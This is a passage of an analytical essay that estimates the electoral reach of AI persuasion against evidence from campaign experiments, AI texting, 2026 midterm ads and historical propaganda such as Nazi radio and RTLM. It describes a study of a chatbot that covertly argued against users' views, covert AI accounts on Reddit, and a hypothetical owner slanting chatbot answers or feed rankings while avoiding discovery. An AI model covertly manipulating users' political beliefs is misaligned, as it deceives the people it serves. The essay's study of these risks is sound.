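Each airing had the largest effect in races for the offices that voters knew least about, which fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation. There was little sign of diminishing returns except at very high volumes. However, candidates rarely have the extreme advantages in the last column, because their opponents usually match their advertising.

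The two teams disagree about how the advertisements work. Spenkuch and Toniatti found no effect on total turnout, but they found evidence that advertising brings out one party's supporters and may keep the other's at home, which they think could explain most of the effect on votes. Sides and colleagues think that advertising mainly changes minds, and they probably have the better case. If advertisements worked by bringing out partisans, a presidential candidate's advertisements should also help the party's other candidates on the same ballot, but in the comparison of neighbouring counties they did not.

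A whole television channel seems to persuade its audience far more than a run of advertisements does. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), who found that the arrival of Fox News on local cable networks raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by about half a percentage point. Because only a small part of the population began watching, this implies a persuasion rate of 11.6%. Spenkuch and Toniatti put the rate for all of a presidential candidate's television advertising at 1.1% for Democrats and 0.4% for Republicans, and calculate that a viewer would have to see about 500 advertisements to match the effect of Fox News. An AI assistant that people consult every day may have more in common with the channel than with the advertisements, but even the channel shifted the presidential vote by only about half a point where it was available.

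### Three explanations for small effects

Small campaign effects could mean that voters are hard to move, that opposing campaigns cancel each other out, or that human campaigners are bad at persuasion. If voters are hard to move, an actor with a large advantage in AI would do little better than a mediocre persuader. If campaigns cancel each other out, that actor should gain a lot when its messages go unanswered. If human campaigners lack skill, it should succeed even against a well-funded opponent.

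The simplest form of cancellation, in which canvassing visits win votes and the other side's replies win them back, cannot explain Kalla and Broockman's results. The opponents did not know which voters had received the persuasive script, so their replies would have reached voters equally whether or not they had heard it. A comparison of the two groups would therefore still have shown an effect of the visits, but it showed none.

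Opposing campaigns' television advertisements cancel each other out to a considerable extent, but this does not hide a large effect. Before the 2008 election, the average adult saw about 45 advertisements for Barack Obama and almost 30 for John McCain. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that these advertisements together affected about 2.2 million voting decisions, but that Obama's advantage of 15 advertisements per person added only about half a million votes to his margin. If McCain had not advertised, Obama's advantage would have been about 45 advertisements per person. At the same rate per advertisement, that would have added about 1.5 million votes to his margin, in an election he won by about 9.5 million.

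The other side's messages and the news reach everyone, and may still cancel out the effect of one more visit. Kalla and Broockman's explanation relies on this. If they are right, an actor would have to keep competing information away from voters to persuade them, which authoritarian governments can attempt but a foreign company or an ordinary campaign cannot. The field experiments also mostly measured single contacts, and many effects too small to detect could add up over a whole campaign.

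Human campaigners have more room to improve than the average effects suggest. Their theories do not tell them which advertisement will work, and they often talk to the wrong people. When Working America used early experiments to choose whom to visit, it gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race, according to a brief published by the Scholars Strategy Network (2017). Kalla and Broockman warn that this kind of result could be a fluke. The estimate also relies on a comparison over time, which needs stronger assumptions than a randomised experiment. The AI conversations before national elections are further evidence that campaigners could do better. In the United States, their effect on stated vote choice was roughly twice that of an average presidential advertisement in Swayable's tests, and in Canada it was more than five times as large, although the two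 kinds of experiment used different measures.

Lack of skill still cannot be the main explanation. The organisation that moved Philadelphia's primary voters by 11 points hardly moved general-election voters a year later, even though the same staff wrote the scripts. The kind of election had changed. The evidence therefore best fits the view that voters are hard to move once they have a party label and plenty of information, and that cancellation and clumsy campaigning matter somewhat less. This is a good reason to expect AI to be much less persuasive in a presidential election than in a conversation about an obscure policy. But the experiments tested only human campaigns, so they do not show how far a more capable persuader could move voters under the same conditions.

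### What one point is worth

Suppose a candidate is losing a two-way race by 496,000 votes to 504,000. If one in every hundred voters switches to the candidate, the candidate wins by 506,000 to 494,000. A candidate losing by 440,000 to 560,000 would still lose by 100,000 votes after the same shift, and would need more than six in every hundred voters to switch to win.

The close race also shows how much the uncertainty in Kalla and Broockman's estimates matters. The trailing candidate needs just over 4,000 people to switch. Both one in 800 and one in 175 count as minimal effects, but a campaign that contacted all one million voters would lose if it persuaded one in 800 (1,250 people) and win if it persuaded one in 175 (about 5,700).

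Some elections are close enough for advertising to decide. Sides and colleagues estimate that winning a vote through television advertising costs about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. At the presidential rate, a $10 million advantage in a single state brings in about 27,000 votes, enough to have tipped Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada, New Hampshire or Maine in 2016. An actor hoping to exploit this would have to pick the right states in advance, and could not change the result of the many contests that are not close. It might do better to target primaries in districts that one party always wins, where the primary effectively chooses the officeholder and the persuader does not have to overcome party labels.

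## Why AI persuasion shrinks outside the experiment

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants have agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use, with 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. The first group used a custom chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

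Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. The hidden effect could therefore be zero, or more than three times the estimate, and still be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

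The gap may exist because the hidden arguments were weak or because people seldom talked to their chatbot about economic policy. If a hidden argument worked as well as the open conversation, the whole one-point effect would require only one participant in 21 to hear it. The rarity of political conversation probably explains a good deal of the gap. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). But NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, from research for a Democratic-aligned firm, that people ask chatbots only 650,000 political questions a week. That would be less than one question a week for every hundred American users.

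Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for a chatbot that waits for users to raise its subject. An owner who cared less about discretion could have it raise the subject itself, though users might find this irritating or suspicious. The open conversation also came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade.

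### Where a campaign loses people

A campaign that does not own a chatbot must get strangers to talk to one before the chatbot can persuade them. Several American campaigns tried this by text message in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that hold thousands of conversations a day using material the campaign has approved. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Despite being "personally pretty against AI", Ace Parsi used one in his run for Congress as a Democrat in heavily Republican West Virginia.

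Few targeted voters reply. Tadepalli cites a midterm campaign in which 1.7% did. The rate was lower before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, when a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a chatbot to text voters the group had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of the more than 1.1 million people texted replied, or about 0.9%, according to figures the group gave for Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

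Companies that sell these systems are more optimistic. Marty Santalucia of the firm Vector Political says that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts (Javaid 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Santalucia also says that the firm had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or only about one per hundred texts. The two statements are consistent if the firm counts only the longer exchanges as conversations.

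It is less clear how long people stay. Tadepalli says that 10–20% of those who replied to the midterm campaign stayed engaged for an hour or more. Santalucia says the same share exchanged ten texts, which could take only a few minutes. The length of the conversation matters because AI's advantage over expert debaters vanished when researchers limited it to writing roughly as much, and as fast, as the debaters did. Text messaging imposes some of the same limits. Javaid reports that Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. A bot could write more once someone was interested, but a person reading on a phone between other tasks may not want a 300-word message about tax policy.

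Telephone calls might hold people's attention better. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, a team led by the political scientist Ethan Busby had AI systems call about 4,300 American adults and argue about government spending on either defence or aid to the poor. The calls lasted two or three minutes and on average moved people towards the AI's position, according to a Russian newspaper summary, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026). Whether the voice sounded male or female made no overall difference. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls*, explains that the team recruited participants through a survey company and had them complete a questionnaire first. Participants also knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can persuade by voice, but it doesn't show how many people would answer an unsolicited call or stay on the line.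 American campaigns may be unable to test this, since Wisconsin Public Radio notes that the Federal Communications Commission made calls with AI-generated voices illegal after robocalls imitated Joe Biden in 2024.

People who do listen must also believe what they hear, and they seem to mind a campaign's intent to persuade them more than its use of AI. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages moved views by almost 10 points, whether they were labeled as written by an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot presented as campaign outreach, and it was less persuasive when they were told it was meant to persuade them. But disclosure may not remove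 the whole effect, because the conversation that moved people by 21 points in Kalla's experiment was openly persuasive.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research measures attitude change in people who have no choice about exposure, and leaves out whether they consider political outreach by AI legitimate. Someone who objects to it can delete the message, and might also think less of the campaign that sent it.

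The table follows ten million texts through these losses.

| Step | Share who continue | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a text | | 10,000,000 |
| Reply | 1.7% | 170,000 |
| Stay in the conversation | 15% | 25,500 |
| Change their minds | 10% | 2,550 |
| Keep the new view months later | 14% | about 360 |

The reply rate comes from the midterm campaign, and 15% is the middle of the range for staying. The last figure is the share of AI's average effect that remained after 5 to 10 months in the study of expert persuaders. Using it assumes that the average effect fades because some people revert completely while others keep their new view, but opinions may not fade that way.

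The 10% persuasion rate is an assumption, and it is probably too high for a presidential candidate and too low for an obscure policy. People who answer campaign texts also differ from people in experiments. Some will already support the candidate, and some will reply only to ask the campaign to stop. The table leaves out any existing supporters whom the chatbot persuades to vote, and they could outnumber the people who change their minds.

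At Wisconsin's reply rate, the campaign would change about 1,400 minds at first, compared with 7,500 to 15,000 at Santalucia's rates. If it sent its texts in the final week, most of the 2,550 people it persuaded would stay persuaded until election day, but about 1,000 might if it sent them a month earlier. Even 15,000 is a small number for ten million texts, although 2,550 votes could decide a very close local race.

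### Better arguments or a bigger audience

In the example, even a persuader that converted everyone who stayed in the conversation would win only 25,500 people, about 0.25% of those it texted. This suggests that exposure matters more than persuasiveness. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

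Doubling either the share of recipients who engage or the share of those who then change their minds doubles the number persuaded, but the first share has more room to grow. If 10% of those who engage already change their minds, better persuasion can raise that number at most tenfold. Only 0.255% of recipients engage, so that share could in principle grow nearly 400-fold. No campaign will get every recipient to engage, but one that got 5% to do so would gain more than one that persuaded everyone who already engages.

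The main objection is that AI may learn to get people's attention. A Republican strategist quoted by Javaid says that in almost all cases a human still writes the first text, and the AI takes over only when someone answers. A better system might write first texts that more people answer, or work out whom to contact and when. AI also does well where people already want to hear arguments. Linch notes that covert AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users on a Reddit forum whose members ask others to change their minds.

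But attention gets scarcer as more campaigns compete for it. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. A Cleveland voter described getting up to five political messages a day. If AI lets every campaign hold unlimited conversations, people will probably answer fewer of them. A superior model would then have to persuade people already irritated by cheaper ones.

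Cost estimates also suggest that attention is the main constraint. Simon cites Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, a saving of between a quarter and a half. AI makes the conversation itself almost free, but the campaign still has to pay for the audience.

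With $10 million, a campaign would persuade 100,000 voters at the traditional price of $100 each and between 133,000 and 208,000 at the AI prices. But it may not be able to reach that many voters at the AI prices, because few people answer texts however many it sends. The $100 estimate may also be too low. Sides and colleagues used election results to estimate the price for television, and their figures for Senate and presidential races were at least twice as high. The $100 estimate must either describe easier conditions or count changes of mind that never become votes.

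### The 2026 midterm elections

The 2026 midterms were the first American elections in which campaigns spent heavily on ads made with AI. By early September, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) had identified at least 164 such ads. Spending had reached $137 million by late October, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), which also reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI. The final total was $187 million, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

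Tadepalli argues from the election results that the advertisements did not work. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, so if the advertisements had changed minds, there should have been a late swing towards Republicans that polls partly missed. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, and Republicans lost badly. Tadepalli adds that campaigns themselves acknowledged the advertisements were not very effective.

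The results count against an enormous effect. If AI advertising could move an electorate by ten points, a party that spent nine times as much as its opponent would be unlikely to do four points worse than the polls predicted. The results can't rule out a modest effect, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. If the advertisements were as effective as ordinary Senate advertisements, which Sides and colleagues estimated cost $200 a vote, the Republican spending advantage of about $150 million would have brought in some 750,000 votes. If about 100 million people voted, that is three quarters of a percentage point, which a polling error of four points could easily hide.

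Even that calculation treats the AI advertisements as an addition to the campaign, when many of them probably replaced advertisements that a human team would have made. Most of the $187 million paid for showing the advertisements, and a campaign would have had to pay for that whoever made them. Where an AI advertisement replaced a human-made one, using AI would affect votes only by as much as the new advertisement was better or worse. Democrats could also answer AI advertisements with ordinary ones.

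We can also learn little from the midterm spending about conversation, where AI has done best in experiments, because most of the money bought finished advertisements that could not answer a viewer's doubts. Campaigns on both sides used texting chatbots, and the two clearest examples, Parsi's campaign and the Wisconsin group, supported Democrats. But 10,000 replies cannot explain Taylor's landslide in Wisconsin. The reply rates are better evidence than the election results, and they show that campaigns had access to persuasive AI but could not get many people to talk to it.

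### When the audience is already there

The result is very different for an actor that already has an audience. If a company runs a chatbot with 100 million users and shifts their support for a policy by one percentage point, it changes the minds of a million people. At the rates in the texting example, a campaign would need to send about 3.9 billion texts to do the same.

Kalla's experiment also found a one-point effect for hidden persuasion, which was described as small. The effect can fairly be called small or large, because the chance of changing any one user's mind is tiny, but there are so many users that the total is large.

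The texting figure of 2,550 depends mainly on how many people reply, while the chatbot figure of one million converts depends on a one-point effect being real. The margin of error on Kalla's estimate of that effect probably includes zero. The chatbot figure also assumes that the effect found among participants would hold for every user. If the users were spread evenly over 20 countries, there would be 50,000 converts in each. The company would also have to avoid discovery while giving millions of people the same slanted advice.

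A platform's owner avoids most of the losses that a campaign suffers. Users open the app themselves and stay because they find it useful or entertaining. They have less reason to suspect a motive than when a candidate's campaign writes to them. They also come back, so the owner can repeat a message before its effect has faded. Kalla's chatbot had all these advantages and still achieved little, which suggests that attention to a platform helps persuasion much less than attention to a political argument does.

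A social media feed may avoid this last problem, because the software that ranks it chooses what users see, whereas a chatbot that waits to be asked depends on them to raise the subject. The feed's owner can put a subject in front of people by moving some posts up and others down. Real people may have written all the posts, so users have no obviously artificial message to distrust. Tadepalli recognises that an AI in control of a platform could manipulate its recommendations, but deliberately leaves this out of the argument about the midterms. Users can still scroll past political posts or leave the platform, which limits how much an owner can promote such posts.

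The owner of a popular feed could gain this kind of influence without superhuman persuasion, by using ordinary software to choose among arguments that humans have already written. A capability lead helps most if it brings in users, for example because people prefer the most capable assistant. The company would then have the audience that campaigns struggle to buy, but it would risk losing its business if those users came to see it as a political campaign.

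## What state propaganda and foreign broadcasting achieved in the twentieth century

Governments that controlled radio in the twentieth century could put a speech between a concert and the sports news, and much of the audience would hear it without having sought out politics. Their record is therefore some guide to what the owner of a widely used AI system might achieve by using it to promote the owner's politics. Propagandists' own accounts are a poor source. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, claimed in August 1933 that his party could not have taken power without radio, but he ran the radio and so had a motive to credit it.

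### How researchers isolate propaganda's effect

People choose what they listen to, so researchers compare places instead of listeners, as in the studies of American television advertising. A radio signal weakens with distance, and weakens further if a hill stands between the transmitter and the receiver. Comparing places by distance alone is unreliable, because whoever builds a transmitter may put it near a big city or near supporters. But if a hill happens to block the signal to one village and not to its neighbour, it should otherwise be unrelated to how the two villages behave.

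Researchers predict how good reception was in each place from the position and power of each transmitter and a map of the terrain. They compare nearby places at similar altitudes and distances from the transmitter, so that most of the remaining difference in reception comes from the hills between each place and the transmitter. They also check whether reception predicts things that the broadcasts could not have caused, such as the results of elections held before the station opened. If it does, the places probably differed in some way other than reception.

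The method can still go wrong. Danning (2018) stresses in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that having reception is not the same as listening. Good studies check reception against surveys or subscription records. Listeners may also pass a message on to people in places without reception, which makes the effect look smaller than it was. And the comparison misses any effect a broadcast had on the whole country equally, for example by changing a minister's mind.

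### German radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) provides an unusually good test of radio's political influence, because the content of German broadcasts changed twice in four years. Before 1929 the stations avoided politics. From 1929 they carried news and speeches that favoured the democratic government, and they gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations campaigned for the Nazis. In the five weeks before the March election, Nazi officials appeared on air 28 times, compared with four times in the previous ten years. Their coalition partner appeared 12 times, and the other parties did not appear at all.

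Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to create enough variation in reception. Adena and colleagues therefore also used distance from the transmitters, while controlling for distance from the nearest large city and for how each district had voted in 1924. This comparison is weaker than one based only on hills, but the timing of the results makes up for much of that. In 1928, when radio was still apolitical, reception made no detectable difference to the Nazi vote. In districts with better reception, the Nazi vote then grew more slowly in 1930 and faster in 1933. A hidden difference between the districts could explain this pattern only if its effect changed direction when the programmes did.

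Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. The 2.9 points that radio added in 1933 are about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November. Part of that effect may be due to the end of anti-Nazi broadcasts, which the government stopped when it started broadcasting its own propaganda.

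This is a large effect for five weeks, but radio did not bring Hitler to power. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 while radio stations opposed the party. It fell to 33.1% in November, and two months later Hitler became chancellor through negotiations among a few politicians. Holding office gave him control of the radio, which he then used to strengthen his position.

Assuming four voters listened to each subscribed radio, Adena and colleagues estimate a persuasion rate of 36.8% for the broadcasts against extremist parties in 1930 and 9.8% for the Nazi broadcasts in 1933. They point out that the Nazi campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. Putting voters off a party is also easier than winning their votes for one, since they only have to stay at home.

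The highest rate they cite, 65%, comes from a study of Russia's 1999 parliamentary election. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared areas with different access to NTV, the only independent television channel, which in effect urged people not to vote for the government's party. Danning notes that the three researchers also used a survey to confirm that people watched NTV more in areas where it was available.

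| Medium | What it urged or favoured | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| NTV, Russia, 1999 | Not voting for the government's party | 65% |
| German radio, 1930 | Not voting for extremist parties | 36.8% |
| Fox News on American cable | Voting Republican | 11.6% |
| German radio, 1933 | Voting for the Nazis | 9.8% |
| American presidential candidates' television advertisements | Voting for the candidate | 0.4–1.1% |

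The two highest rates are less extraordinary than they look. A persuasion rate counts only people who did not already agree, which for a message against a party means the party's own supporters. If a message reaches half of all voters and lowers a party's support from 30% to 24%, it has persuaded 40% of the supporters it reached. Raising support from 30% to 36% with the same reach would mean persuading only 17% of the non-supporters reached, because there are more of them.

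Nazi radio persuaded about the same share of the people it reached as Fox News did in a free country, even though the Nazis had a near-monopoly of the airwaves and had arrested Communist leaders. The comparison is a little unfair because Fox News had years to persuade its viewers, while the Nazis had five weeks. It still suggests that persuasion rates of around 10% do not require a dictatorship.

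Radio may have done more to recruit activists than to win votes. Adena and colleagues attribute 58% of new Nazi party memberships in the first months after Hitler took office to radio. By then, belonging to the ruling party had obvious advantages, so some of these people may have joined because they heard who was in charge rather than because an argument persuaded them.

### When propaganda backfires

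The effects of Nazi broadcasts in the later 1930s depended heavily on what listeners already believed. Adena and colleagues measured popular anti-Semitism by deportations of Jews before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans, and by readers' letters to the anti-Semitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. On average, a city with a radio signal one standard deviation stronger had 21% more deportations and 22% more letters.

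Radio had opposite effects in different cities. In cities where mobs attacked Jews during the Black Death in 1349, its effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times as large as in the average city. In cities whose Jewish community was not attacked at that time, a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false thought less of the regime as a result and became more willing to resist it.

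Radio worked best in a similar pattern of places whether earlier anti-Semitism was measured by a massacre six centuries before or by votes for an extreme nationalist party in 1924. The evidence that the broadcasts backfired in tolerant cities rests mainly on the medieval measure, which may seem a remote guide to attitudes in 1937. If they did backfire, at least some of their effect must have come from changes in what people believed. Had anti-Semites only learned from the broadcasts that nobody would punish them, there might have been no effect in tolerant cities, but people there should not have become less likely to denounce their neighbours.

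### What Nazi schools left behind

Germans who were children under the Nazis still held more anti-Semitic views than other Germans half a century later. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, compared people by year of birth, using surveys from 1996 and 2006. One question, according to their article *Taught to hate*, was whether Jews were trying to exploit their victim status for financial gain. People born in the 1920s and 1930s had much more negative views of Jews. Someone born in 1930 was 15 when the regime fell and 66 at the time of the first survey, after five decades of public life that mostly contradicted what Nazi teachers had said.

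People of the same age share many other experiences, in this case including a wartime childhood. But the increase was greatest among those born in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, which wartime hardship would not obviously explain. Voigtländer and Voth think schooling was probably more effective than radio or cinema.

The effects on German children lasted far longer than those of AI conversations, which mostly faded within months. Participants in the AI experiments heard one argument from a stranger, whereas German children heard the same message for years from teachers they had to obey, at an age when they had few other views to set against it.

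### Hate radio in Rwanda

Hutu extremists with close ties to the government founded the radio station RTLM in 1993, and it broadcast calls for the extermination of Rwanda's Tutsi minority during the genocide of 1994. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages in the same district where, because of Rwanda's many hills, the signal reached different shares of each village's area. It measured violence by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for violence by individuals.

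During the 1994 Rwandan genocide, complete coverage of a village by the radio station RTLM raised the number of people later prosecuted for the violence by an estimated 62–69% compared with no coverage. The signal reached only a small part of most villages, so the estimated national effect was much smaller, at about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a state station with less extreme broadcasts, made no detectable difference.

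Yanagizawa-Drott attributes 29% of militia violence to RTLM but only 6.5% of violence by other people. Most of the extra militia violence occurred because neighbouring villages had reception, which suggests the broadcasts mobilised a few militia members who then recruited others or led attacks nearby.

These estimates cover more than persuasion. RTLM told listeners that the authorities would not punish them for killing Tutsis, and its message of "kill or be killed" was also a threat to Hutus who refused to take part. The threat was credible because militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Nobody knows how many people would have responded to the same broadcasts from a station without armed backing. Nobody can calculate a persuasion rate either, because there are no figures for how many people listened.

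Many researchers doubt that RTLM mattered so much. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus reports a survey of 210 perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most had joined after local leaders or groups of violent men approached them in person. Straus also finds that most of the killing took place in April, while the most inflammatory surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards.

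The survey is only weak evidence against Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, because a true effect of 10% is quite plausible if 15% of perpetrators say that radio led them to take part. Recruits also might not have known that the man who recruited them had been listening to RTLM. Straus accepts that radio stirred some hardliners to action and helped to coordinate local elites. The timing of the broadcasts is harder to reconcile with a large effect, although few recordings from April survive. Straus mainly argues that broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out that comparing villages with different reception cannot disprove this.

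In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, an article for the American free-speech organisation FIRE, Danning questions whether reception is a good measure of listening in Rwanda. Rwandans often listened in groups and worked on slopes where reception was better than in the valleys. One militia member used to listen to RTLM on the roof of a shop, then climb down and tell people what had been broadcast. This makes the estimate of RTLM's effect less certain, but does not show that it is too high. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing them with villages with good reception probably understates the effect.

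Danning also tested whether knowing a village's reception helped predict how much violence took place there, and found that it hardly did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because something that caused a tenth of the violence can easily add little to predictions when villages differ in many other ways. Similarly, a drug can save lives without helping a doctor guess which patients will die.

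The power of the transmitters is also in doubt. Yanagizawa-Drott places a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali, but Straus cites a technician who testified that the one on Mount Muhe was the weaker of the two. If the technician was right, the map of predicted reception is wrong in many places. Errors of this kind usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one, so I still treat 10% as a reasonable central estimate, with a wide margin on both sides.

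### Broadcasts from abroad

The German and Rwandan stations broadcast to their own countries with the backing of people in power. An outside actor with an AI lead would be more like a foreign broadcaster, and foreign broadcasters have a mixed record.

Wartime Italy is the most encouraging case for an actor seeking political influence through persuasion. Sunspots affect how far some radio waves travel, so BBC reception in Italy varied over time for reasons unrelated to the war. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci and colleagues, 2020) used this variation, and Danning reports that it found a link between BBC reception and resistance activity late in the war. But the BBC had unusual advantages. Many of its listeners hated the occupation they were living under, and the Allied armies were already fighting their way up the country.

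In Croatia, a foreign station turned listeners against the country it came from. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, studied villages that could pick up Serbian public radio a decade after the war between Croats and Serbs. The station was meant for Serbs in Serbia, but many Croats listened, mainly for the non-political programmes. Villages with reception had more votes for extreme nationalist parties and more anti-Serb graffiti. A laboratory experiment confirmed that hearing the broadcasts increased hostility towards Serbs. A foreign source can therefore attract a large audience and still lose influence with it. Serbia was not trying to win these listeners over, so the case does not show what a careful campaign would have done.

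West German television reached much of East Germany throughout the Cold War, and Kern and Hainmueller (2009) found that it made East Germans more content with their regime. Danning cites a later study by Crabtree and colleagues that found no link between the availability of these broadcasts and protests. The most likely explanation is that viewers watched for entertainment, which made life under the regime more bearable. If foreign broadcasts could undermine a dictatorship, they should have done so in East Germany, because they came from a free and richer neighbour.

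In Kalla's experiment with hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use, people similarly kept using the product while their politics barely changed. A popular foreign AI system could easily end up like West German television, with millions of loyal, grateful users who are no more inclined to do what its owner wants.

### What an outside actor with an AI lead would have

The largest effects occurred where the propagandist controlled most of what people heard. Opposition parties could not answer the Nazis on the radio in 1933. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans. Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM's effect was about half as strong where primary schooling was one standard deviation above average, perhaps because people there could read newspapers. If a foreign company owned the most popular AI assistant in a country, users would still have television, newspapers, friends and other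 companies' assistants. The government could also block the assistant much more easily than it could keep out a radio signal.

An AI lead would help most with finding a receptive audience. Radio sends everyone the same programme, so Nazi broadcasts that encouraged anti-Semites also antagonised tolerant listeners. An AI system talks to people one at a time, so it can find out what they think before it tries to persuade them, and could leave hostile users alone. Tailoring the arguments has so far produced only small gains in experiments, but choosing whom to approach may matter more. This would help an outsider strengthen opinions that a population already holds more than it would help reverse them.

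An outsider could also call on people to act together. Chatbots can already get sympathisers to sign petitions, and RTLM's effect on militias suggests that reaching a few organisers can matter more than reaching a large audience. But much of what listeners learned from RTLM was what the authorities wanted and would tolerate, and an outsider cannot promise people that their own police will leave them alone.

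An outsider with an AI lead also usually cannot threaten people in another country. A company has no soldiers, and a state would need forces close enough for people to expect them to arrive, as Italians could in 1944. Its influence would then no longer come from AI alone. In Germany and Rwanda, the propagandists already held office, or were close to those who did, before their broadcasts had the effects described here. An outsider would have to gain power in another country without the advantages those propagandists got from being in or near office.

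Access to children is more realistic, since they use chatbots for homework and conversation, and a ministry might adopt a foreign AI tutor for its schools. But parents and teachers would see much of what the tutor said, and a ministry that disliked the lessons could cancel the contract. The method would also be slow. A ten-year-old who started lessons with the tutor could not vote for about eight years, and would probably not hold a senior government post for another twenty or thirty.

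## Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Human campaigners, state propagandists and current AI systems have all had limited influence on people. A more capable AI could do much better only if greater skill can still bring much more influence. A ceiling would be a level of influence that no persuader could exceed in a given situation, however intelligent. Economists have proved that a ceiling exists for perfectly rational listeners, but it is much less clear whether one exists for real people.

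### How far a rational listener can be moved

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially think the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and the judge will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result honestly.

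The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30% who are guilty if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor does best with an imperfect test that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She does this knowing that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the test to get convictions.

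No investigation can do better. Evidence may raise or lower a rational listener's belief, but the average of the beliefs she might end up with must equal the belief she started with. If she expected to become more convinced on average, she should already be more convinced. Suppose the persuader raises her belief to the threshold t in a share p of cases. Her belief in the other cases cannot be below zero, so the average is at least p × t. That average equals her starting belief, μ, which gives:

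p ≤ μ/t

For the judge, this is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication with a rational listener would gain the persuader more.

The bound restricts a persuader less when the listener is already close to convinced. If a minister thinks a policy 45% likely to work and will adopt it at 50%, the best possible persuader can succeed at most 90% of the time. If the minister starts at 5% and needs 80%, the limit is about 6%. These figures average over all the ways the facts might turn out. When the facts favour the persuader, honest evidence can take a rational listener from 5% to near certainty.

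The prosecutor's gain also depends on the verdict being a yes-or-no decision. If a minister set a budget in proportion to her confidence in a policy, no choice of evidence could change the average budget.

### When the listener misjudges the source

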